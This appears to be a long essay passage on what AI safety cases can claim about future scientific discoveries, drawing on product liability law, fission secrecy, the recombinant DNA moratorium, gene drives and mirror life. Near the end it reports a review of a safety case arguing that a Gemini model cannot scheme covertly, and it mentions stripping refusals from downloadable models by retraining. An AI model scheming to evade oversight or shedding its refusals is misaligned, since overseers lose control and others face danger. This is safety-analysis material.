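Since 1985, European Union product liability law has required producers to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. But most countries allow a "development-risks defence", under which a producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. According to the Council of the EU's text, new technologies such as AI had made the old law uncertain, including the meaning of "product". The new law explicitly covers software and keeps the defence.

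Under the 1985 law, the defence depended on what people could have known when the producer first put the product into circulation, but the new defence also covers the time during which the product remains under the manufacturer's control. The maker of a kettle usually loses control of it at the sale, while a company that keeps updating its software may have to keep up with science for as long as it does so.

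### How much must a producer know?

The defence depends on whose knowledge counts. Under the United Kingdom's version of the 1985 law, the test was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission challenged this wording in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), arguing that it excused a company for doing what others in its industry did, when the original law required an objective test.

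The Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the test is objective and includes the most advanced scientific knowledge, regardless of industry practice, provided that knowledge was accessible when the product went into circulation. It still dismissed the Commission's case, because British judges could read the British wording this way and the Commission had not shown that they would refuse.

The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, said that a single scientist's warning of a danger can be enough to defeat the defence, even if most colleagues disagree. He added that a company could not reasonably be expected to know of a study that a researcher in Manchuria had published only in Chinese in a local journal. On this reading, Ida Noddack's article on uranium would probably have counted as accessible knowledge, since the leading laboratories knew it, but Szilard's secret patent would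 not have counted.

Judges have also disagreed about dangers that people know of but cannot detect. In 2001 the English High Court heard claims from more than 100 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis, but for much of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known. Two years earlier, a court in Amsterdam had accepted the defence for a transfusion that infected a patient with HIV, since no available test could have detected the virus so soon after the donor caught it.

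The English reading distinguishes a known open question from a mechanism that nobody has conceived. A producer who sells a product despite knowing of a possible danger is liable if the danger is real, and producers avoid liability only if nobody could have named the danger.

### Should the producer pay anyway?

Producers argue that liability for unknowable defects serves no purpose, because nobody can take precautions against them. Insurers cannot easily price such a risk, so they may refuse to cover it or charge so much that companies abandon useful products. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, supported the defence in a 2004 report for the Commission, arguing that it protects innovation.

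Critics reply that when the producer escapes liability, the loss falls on the injured person, who knew even less about the product and earned nothing from selling it. The drug thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, was a main reason for making liability stricter. In 1978 a British royal commission warned that the defence could leave the victims of another such disaster without compensation.

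A producer can also spread the loss across all its buyers. If an undiscoverable defect injures one buyer in 100,000 and each injury costs €500,000, adding €5 to the price would pay for all the injuries. Liability also gives companies a reason to keep looking for dangers after the sale, although for software the new law already gives them some reason to do so, because it takes into account the period when the manufacturer controls the product.

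Some countries' experience suggests that innovation can continue without the defence. Finland and Luxembourg refused to allow it for any product, and Germany holds drug companies liable for harmful medicines without allowing it. German firms have kept developing medicines. But this is weak evidence, because they sell most of their products under other countries' laws and German law caps their liability.

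The new directive lets countries keep such exceptions. The *eu product liability directive 101 chart*, a short legal summary, explains that a new exception must be specific, justified and proportionate, and that the government must notify the Commission and wait before applying it.

Even without the defence, liability has limits. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*, a law firm's guide, says the right to compensation ends 10 years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The danger from CFCs took 44 years to come to light, longer than either period. Companies' ability to pay is another limit. If the defect in the earlier example injured one in ten of a million buyers, the damages would come to €50 billion. Few companies could pay that, so the victims would go without much of the compensation they were owed.

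### A named assumption, an excluded question and an allocated loss

| | Cryptography | Waste disposal | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people claim | Breaking the system would solve a problem believed hard | Doses will stay below a limit for 10,000 years or more | The product is as safe as people may expect |
| How they treat future knowledge | Name an assumption that it could refute | Exclude it from the assessment | Decide who pays if it reveals a defect |
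| What happens if the claim fails | Operators replace the algorithm | Regulators revise the assessment while the site is open | The producer pays, or the injured person bears the loss |

Users learn most about what could go wrong from the cryptographers' method. The assumption that nobody can quickly solve a certain problem covers every method of solving it, including those nobody has conceived. Castryck and Decru's attack surprised almost everyone, but it was immediately clear which assumption had failed and which systems depended on it. However, writing down such a broad assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true. The method also requires a precise problem, and an AI developer making a similar claim about dangerous discoveries would have trouble finding one.

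Excluding future discoveries from a safety claim does not require a precisely defined problem, but the claim then gives no information about the hazards those discoveries could create. The exclusion is easiest to defend where new knowledge is unlikely to make the hazard much worse. Cryptographers could not sensibly use it, because new mathematics is what they fear.

Product liability is the only one of the three that compensates people who get hurt. It needs no forecast, because a court considers afterward what people could have known. But compensation prevents harm only by giving companies a reason to be careful, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed everything it owns.

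All three methods also depend on how quickly the harm arrives. Operators may need years to replace an algorithm, WIPP's reviews are at least five years apart, and the hepatitis claimants waited roughly a decade for their judgment. Fallout from Castle Bravo, however, began to land on Rongelap within hours of the test.

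## Has anyone acted on a hazard before it could be produced?

Some harms arrive too fast for anyone to replace an algorithm or revise a licence, so the only protection is to keep people from producing the hazard. Scientists have tried this with atomic bombs, genetically engineered microbes, gene drives and mirror-image life. The results range from a pact that collapsed within a week to a moratorium that apparently nobody broke.

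### Szilard asks physicists to keep quiet

Szilard began asking for secrecy more than three years before anyone discovered fission. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, in 1935. Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction he envisaged would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he had patented the idea to make money. Szilard predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

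Szilard tried again when news of fission reached New York in January 1939. Fermi, who had moved to Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later explained that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen.

Only two groups were testing whether fission released neutrons, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to stop publishing, and said he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, describing his own work on fission without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

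Nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission released. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to hold back its papers, and Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

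Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled that the report was about a different, harmless effect. Joliot answered that he would publish anyway, and on 22 April his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared in *Nature*. The published estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

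Joliot believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed discoveries to attract money for research on nuclear power. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, writes that refugees led the effort because American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly knew what to do.

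### The papers that American physicists withheld

Szilard had more success after the war began. In February 1940 he withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. German physicists later measured carbon's neutron absorption incorrectly and gave up on carbon. They tried to use deuterium instead but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

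In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin turned these private favours into a system. He persuaded journal editors to send his committee any paper related to fission before printing it. The committee released harmless papers and circulated the others among a few researchers, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government help.

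Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley had just published an important paper on their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. It had not occurred to them that their work had anything to do with fission, so they weren't defying the calls for secrecy.

For American physicists, the drawbacks of secrecy were mostly delayed credit and less criticism from colleagues. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. The secrecy probably slowed Germany down, but it was never meant to stop everyone from building the weapon, and both Szilard and Fermi went on to work on the Manhattan Project.

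### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment in 1971 after other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

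In a July 1974 open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the experiments involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven signatories knew of no actual harm, but they could not say how the new bacteria would behave.

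Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was probably easier to accept because it covered only some experiments and would last only until an international conference could discuss them. That conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists, plus lawyers and journalists.

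The participants replaced the moratorium with precautions that increased with the risk of the experiment, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos calling Asilomar "incredibly messy and human", although people often remember it as a model of scientific self-government. By Campos's account, the scientists began to settle on guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

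Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since carried out countless recombinant DNA experiments with no known harm to public health. The feared epidemics did not come even after the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, which is evidence that biologists had overestimated many of the dangers. The safety record alone is weaker evidence of this, because the precautions could also explain it.

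The rules slowed some useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team took its attempt to copy the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the rules required the highest level of containment. The attempt failed. Genentech succeeded first, using DNA that chemists had made from scratch, which the rules did not cover. Insulin was harmless, but a rule that restricts one method can just as easily miss a different route to a dangerous product.

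### A warning before the first CRISPR gene drive

Esvelt and colleagues published their proposal for CRISPR gene drives in July 2014, before they had built one. Some of them also wrote an article in *Science* calling for public discussion and better regulation. They already had a clear idea of the hazard from Burt's work. As a partial remedy, they suggested a second drive that would overwrite the first.

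The disadvantage of warning publicly about gene drives was that anyone could learn from the warning how to build one. Gantz and Bier's yellow fruit flies, which carried a gene drive, hatched five months later, though the two might well have produced them without the warning.

In July 2015 more than two dozen researchers, including Esvelt, Burt, Gantz and Bier, published recommendations in *Science* for keeping gene drives inside laboratories. They advised using more than one kind of containment, because any single barrier can fail. For example, researchers can keep insects behind several doors and study tropical species where they could not survive outdoors. They can also leave the gene for the cutting enzyme out of the drive and supply it separately, so that an escaped animal's offspring would soon lose the ability to spread the drive. The Harvard group had already done this in yeast.

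Nobody has reported an accidental release of a CRISPR gene drive. The safeguards required some extra work but let everyone continue their research, so scientists had little reason to ignore them. The safeguards would not stop somebody who wanted to release a drive.

### What a mirror organism would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror organism, both would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all these units would have to be reversed at once.

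A mirror bacterium would work just like an ordinary one internally, but it would interact differently with other living things. Immune cells detect bacteria with handed receptors, and a mirror molecule might fit them as badly as a right hand fits a left glove. The immune system also has to cut foreign proteins into pieces to produce many kinds of antibody, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium.

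In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through many ecosystems. The 38 authors thought the ability to make them was "likely at least a decade away". They wrote that nobody should create a mirror organism, and funders should not pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror organisms would be safe. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They proposed no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which could be used in long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

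Chemists at Purdue University had raised the danger in 1992, when another team made the first mirror-image protein, but hardly anyone followed up on their warning. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund work towards mirror bacteria. John Glass, who took part, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was "cool" and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million that year and that funders in China and Europe supported related work.

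Esvelt began studying the risks around the same time. In 2022 he described his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other specialists with the same hope. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence, but could not. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. The immunologist Timothy Hand had not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps of the immune response, in which immune cells have to detect the invading cells.

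### Objections to the warning

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence for immune evasion is weak. He points out in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work, because they do not depend on handedness. Other critics note that some sugars on microbes' surfaces already come in both forms, and immune systems recognise both. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

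The most direct way to settle the argument would be to make a mirror bacterium, which is what the 38 researchers want to prevent. But scientists can test parts of the claim safely, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work. Its computer simulations suggest, contrary to Perrin, that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Ireland reports that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain.

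Society would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, even if the critics turn out to be right. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few foreseeable benefits. The main one is manufacturing mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways.

The decision about mirror ribosomes, mirror-image copies of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, is harder. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China argues that they could produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can, and that making a living mirror organism is still far beyond present science. Adamala would stop before the ribosome because she thinks the steps from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Sebastian Oehm, who also co-wrote the warning, told BBC Science Focus that a limit should not come "just before the final bad outcome", because a small violation would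 then put the world at risk.

### What funders and governments have decided

Ireland reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that the risks are not severe. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not pay for such work. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has not gone as far, but has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

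UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror life, but none was in force in early 2026. Many of the nearly 100 scientists and ethicists who met in Paris in June 2025 thought self-regulation would not be enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations for governments. Its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

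Unlike Szilard, most people working on mirror life want openness. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials and skills are spread around the world and because countries that hide their work may frighten each other into a race. It recommends that the United States start by talking to China.

Scientists have kept to the informal agreement so far, but it has not faced a hard test because nobody can make a mirror bacterium today.

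### Few groups, all within reach

In all four cases, someone could describe the hazard well enough to say which work should stop or change. Few groups could do that work, and the people who gave the warning knew most of them or could write to them. Breit could reach American physicists through a few journals, and Adamala and Glass had worked on technology that could lead to mirror life.

Even so, the first warning usually came years before researchers agreed on anything.

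| | First warning | Researchers' agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Szilard's letter to Lindemann, 1935 | Breit's committee, 1940 | 5 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Objections to Berg's experiment, 1971 | Moratorium, 1974 | 3 years |
| Gene drives | Burt's proposal, which urged caution, 2003 | Laboratory safeguards, 2015 | 12 years |
| Mirror life | Purdue chemists, 1992 | Warning in *Science*, 2024 | 32 years |

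Ignoring an early warning is often reasonable, since many of the things people warn about never become possible. In these cases, most scientists waited until the capability looked close, or at least possible. They could wait because they still had time to act at that point. If AI shortened the time from a discovery to a working capability to a few months, waiting that long could leave no time to act.

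The mirror-life warning came furthest ahead of the capability, before anyone had solved the main scientific problems. It is therefore the best evidence that people can act on a hazard that depends on science not yet done. But the missing science was a known open question, because biologists already knew that they couldn't build a living cell from non-living parts, and they knew what a mirror version of one would be.

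### When nobody has conceived the hazard

Without a description of the hazard, nobody knows whom to contact or what to ask of them. Szilard's 1935 plan would not have stopped the discovery of fission even if every physicist he had in mind had accepted it. Hahn and Strassmann worked in Berlin, outside the proposed pact, and thought they were studying radium. Even McMillan and Abelson, who worked in the United States after fission was well known, did not see that their paper was sensitive.

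Some hazards also begin without anyone working towards them. *Robust to what?*, Torchbearer Community's essay on AI and unknown threats, describes the case of ritonavir, an HIV drug that Abbott launched in 1996. Two years later, a new crystal form that hardly dissolves appeared in Abbott's American factory. Each crystal seeded more, and eventually neither that factory nor one in Italy could make the original form. Replacing the capsules with a new formulation took years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

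People can search for unknown dangers or build defences that work against many of them, but they cannot agree to stop work that nobody can identify. Drug manufacturers already do this kind of searching. Chemists had long known that drugs can crystallise in more than one form, and manufacturers now routinely search for other forms before selling a drug. The essay's conclusion that "We cannot defend against the threats we are unable even to conceive" is therefore too strong.

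### When more people can try

A voluntary agreement also becomes more fragile as the number of groups grows, because a single refusal can end it, as one ended Szilard's plan in April 1939. If each group independently has a 99% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, with five groups, and 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, with 500.

The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen the range of people who might attempt it. AI could have the same effect by supplying expertise that only a few laboratories have now. Forecasts may not account for this. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay on the 2024 warning, judged mirror life to be decades away but explicitly set aside any large speed-up from AI. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein,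 2026) gave a range of 10 to 30 years, the same as the estimate published with the 2024 warning.

If many more people could use AI to pursue a dangerous project, it might be easier to reach the companies that make the models than to reach all of those people. There are far fewer leading AI developers than biology laboratories, and a developer can train its models to refuse to help with mirror bacteria. But this only works for a hazard that somebody has described, and if a model can be downloaded, people can remove its refusals by retraining it.

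AI might also help people notice hazards earlier. Glass told Ornes that the danger of mirror life went unrecognised partly because chemists, synthetic biologists and immunologists did not know enough about each other's work. A model trained on the literature of all three fields could connect their findings sooner, but it could also do this for a user who wanted to cause harm.

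## What can a safety case responsibly claim about future discoveries?

Nobody can organise a moratorium on a hazard that nobody has thought of, but a safety case still needs a top-level claim. A developer could make any of four claims about future discoveries. Ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, they range from ruling out danger permanently to accepting that harm may happen and limiting only its size.

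| | Wording | Evidence it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent claim | No discovery will make this system catastrophically dangerous | A proof or natural experiment that covers every mechanism | One discovery refutes it |
| Dated claim | Given science as of a stated date, this system is acceptably safe for its stated use | A thorough search for hazards under that science, with tests and safeguards | Somebody already knew of a hazard, or new science creates one |
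| Marginal claim | This system adds little to anyone's ability to make or exploit dangerous discoveries | A comparison with a stated baseline | The baseline drifts, or small additions accumulate |
| Limited-harm claim | Whatever the mechanism, the harm will stay below a stated limit | Tested limits on access, materials, scale or reversibility | A discovery gets round the limit |

### Ruling out every future discovery

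A permanent claim, that a system will stay safe whatever scientists later discover, would reassure people most, but developers can almost never support it. A mathematical proof could support such a claim because it can rule out methods that nobody has tried, as the proof about matrix multiplication does. A natural experiment could too, such as the cosmic rays that have struck the Earth for billions of years. Developers of a general-purpose AI model have neither, because a proof would need a definition of every way to do harm, which nobody can give, and no natural process has already tested the model.

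The history of science cannot show that the risk from future discoveries is low enough. Even if no discovery in 400 years of modern science had ever made a harmless technology catastrophic, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75% a year, on the rate of such discoveries, treating each year as an independent trial. The sample case in Buhl and colleagues requires a risk below 1 in 10 million a year. The developers would have to justify the remaining factor of 75,000 on other grounds.

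A safety case for a very narrow system can come close to ruling out hazards from future discoveries. A chess program that outputs only legal moves has a few thousand possible outputs, and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would make any of them dangerous. The claim is believable only because the program can do so little.

### Fixing the date

The dated claim takes present science as given, much as the American rules for nuclear waste do. It can be true even if a later discovery makes the system dangerous. The evidence for it comes from ordinary safety-case work on the hazards that current science makes possible.

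The knowledge date needs a definition, because "science as of 1 December 2026" could mean what scientists had published or what anyone knew. Published work is easier to check but leaves out secret discoveries. That week, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. A safety case based only on published papers could have been wrong about those systems on the day it was signed. A developer cannot vouch for what others keep secret, but unreleased models now make discoveries, so a dated claim should cover the published literature and everything the developer itself has found.

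Anthropic already dates its risk reports. Under version 3.4 of its policy, each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, and a new report follows every three to six months. The latest coverage date can therefore be about seven months old just before a new report appears. The coverage date determines which models and safeguards a report describes, but not which scientific knowledge it assumes. It could do both if the company's experts rechecked the science for each report.

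### Adding a little to the risk

A developer can avoid estimating the total risk by claiming that its model hardly changes that risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as the difference from a baseline. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening this year without a model and a 2.1% chance with it, the absolute risk is 2.1% and the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

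Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Testers can give one group the model and another group a search engine, but they cannot run a similar experiment on the whole world to count catastrophes. Other industries also use comparisons. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

Lee and colleagues give an example where a marginal claim works fairly well. A government normally has two people score each bid for a contract, and a pilot project replaced one of them with an AI model. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the claim was only that the new pair would do no worse than the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, two people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a person paired with the model was inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The difference is too small to show that the model helped, but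 the claim didn't require that. The comparison was possible because two people could still score the same bids. There is no equivalent baseline for dangerous discoveries, because nobody knows how many of them people would make without the model.

The choice of baseline can hide a growing risk. Suppose each new model raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5% over the previous one. Each developer could truthfully call its addition small, but after 20 releases the chance would be about 2.7 times what it was at the start (1.05²⁰). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem when companies compare new models with the riskiest ones already available, and finds that their policies are inconsistent about which baseline to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about models whose weights anyone can download.

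A fixed baseline avoids the drift. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline. Comparing the fifteenth release in the example with a baseline like that would reveal that the risk had doubled.

### When competitors set the baseline

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, would let it relax a safeguard if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival.

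The reasoning is that a determined attacker would use the rival's model instead. That holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing extra from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions, and consider the last unlikely to hold because two models may have different strengths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that such a clause makes a company's risk tolerance depend on other companies, when the company should have set it beforehand.

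Marginal risk can even be zero for everyone who contributes to a disaster. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who has worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can say that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at its mine. Courts in some countries would still hold them all liable.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. This is about right when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is just under 3%, and removing one developer lowers it by about one percentage point. But if each has a 50% chance, the total is 87.5%, and removing one lowers it only to 75%. Each developer could then report a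 marginal risk of 12.5 percentage points, a quarter of the risk it would pose alone, because the other two are so dangerous.

A single model's small contributions can also add up. A model that makes each of a million scientists 1% more productive adds as much research as 10,000 extra scientists would. Some of that research could lead to a dangerous discovery, but a trial that measured how much the model helped one person would probably miss the effect.

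Anthropic explains why companies are still drawn to marginal claims. Its earlier policies committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. Version 3.4 of its policy does require the company to report the absolute risk that remains from each threat. If a marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must explicitly approve the report. Publishing both the absolute and marginal risk is a sensible minimum, because readers cannot tell from the marginal figure alone whether the world is already in serious danger.

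### Limiting the harm whatever its cause

The limited-harm claim relies on something that every large harm would require, so it does not depend on predicting how a harm would arise. The limit on a store of TNT works the same way.

*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) argues that the need for specialised equipment, scarce or regulated ingredients and, above all, tacit knowledge limits how much harm AI can do through chemistry. A developer can cite these limits in a safety case, but it does not control them and may not notice when they weaken.

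The developer controls other limits. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes the distinctive danger of automated research to systems that combine knowledge and planning with the ability to buy materials and carry out experiments. A developer can let a model plan experiments without letting it order chemicals or operate a laboratory. It can also restrict access to known users and cap how much each can ask. If one suggestion in 1,000 is both new and useful, a user who can get only 50 suggestions a week will wait about 20 weeks for one.

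Reversibility is the hardest limit to rely on. A developer can switch off a model within minutes, which may stop harm from a machine that the model controls, but it will not stop harm from a recipe that a user has already learned or copied.

Critics can object that a limit also depends on people knowing the routes to harm. A discovery can open a new route, as plutonium did for the atomic bomb and CRISPR did for gene drives.

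This objection is correct, but some limits require weaker assumptions than others. Restricting a particular ingredient works only if no other ingredient can replace it. Restricting who can use the model requires only that people need an account to get its help, which is true in every branch of science. Developers can also test access restrictions today by hiring people to try to break in.

Even when both approaches rest on assumptions, the one with fewer is usually better. Suppose a safety case depends on twenty assumptions about separate mechanisms, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 18%. For a case that depends on three such assumptions about access, logging and shutdown, it is about 3%. The advantage disappears if the three are much more likely to be wrong than the twenty. The lapse in Anthropic's biological filters shows that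 a simple safeguard can be very unreliable.

### Safety cases that developers keep up to date

A safety claim tied to a specific date starts to go out of date as soon as somebody signs it, so developers need a way to maintain it. Lee and colleagues propose a "discovery-driven evaluation" pattern for systems whose hazards nobody can list in advance. Its sample top claim is that "AI system X is safe for interaction tasks in context C under control K."

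Three arguments support the claim. The developers first show that they enforce the controls, such as isolation and limits on how fast people can use the system. When testing reveals a new hazard, they explain its cause and fix it, for example by tracing a leak of hidden instructions to a particular mechanism and adding a filter. They then measure how often the problem still occurs and show that the rate is below a threshold. They keep searching for hazards and feed the results into monitoring that can reopen the case.

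"Discovery" here means a discovery about the system. The pattern needs a knowledge date in its top claim to deal with discoveries about the world, but can otherwise stay much the same. When somebody publishes a dangerous result in chemistry, the developers work out how the system could help exploit it, add a safeguard and test again.

The pattern builds on work in aviation. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed that engineers manage a safety case throughout a system's life instead of finishing it before the system enters service. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), engineers working at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the idea to aircraft that use AI to taxi and land. They attached measurements to the claims and assumptions in the safety case and set a threshold for each measurement.

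Suppose that an aircraft landed short of its target twice in 1,000 test flights, a rate of 0.2%. The engineers would then expect one short landing in the next 500 flights. If they see four, they recalculate the rate from all the flights:

(2 + 4) / (1,000 + 500) = 0.4%.

They use the doubled rate to re-estimate the accident risk. If the new estimate is still below the safety target, they can improve the safeguards or accept the higher risk. If it is above the target, Denney and colleagues' rule is to stop operating.

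This rule reacts to evidence from the aircraft's own flights. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which concerns automated vehicles, also relies mainly on data from the road, though new laws, standards and best practices can also prompt a revision. Operating data would give no warning of a discovery made elsewhere. Staff at the technical library of 1938 could have monitored every answer it gave about uranium without seeing anything unusual. Even in robotics, where the measurements are easier, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* reports that practical uses of dynamic safety cases are still rare.

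### A register, triggers and an expiry date

To catch discoveries made elsewhere, developers first need a register of the scientific assumptions behind the case. Each entry should name the claims that depend on the assumption, the result that would refute it, and a person responsible for watching the field. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* explains that one change to a safety case can force many others, and that engineers have trouble finding them all in badly organised documents. A good register lists the dependent claims so that a developer can see at once what a discovery has undermined, as SIKE's users could.

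A trigger is a named event that forces a review, such as the publication of a method for making a regulated chemical from unregulated ones. The triggers in current rules are mostly events inside the AI company. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a much more capable model, or when an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for regular updates as models improve and gain new capabilities. Neither provision mentions a discovery that makes an unchanged model more dangerous.

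Triggers work only for events that somebody thought to name. An expiry date covers some of this gap because it limits how long a safety case can go without review, even when nothing on the register has happened. It does not help reviewers recognise a danger.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which these parts were missing. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers found no adequate account of how long the argument would hold or what would invalidate it. They considered this a fundamental problem because some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack also make an AI product more useful, so the developer was working to add them. The reviewers want developers to state how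 long a case is valid, which changes trigger a new evaluation, and how they will notice if something undermines the case.

Finally, somebody needs the power to restrict or withdraw the system, and should use it before the review is complete. The DeepMind review took six people about one day a week for three months. A company that waited that long after a trigger would leave the system running throughout the most dangerous period. It is safer to switch off the affected abilities first and restore them if the review finds no problem. Likewise, the system should not keep running by default if the safety case expires and nobody renews it.

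### Why nobody can withdraw released weights

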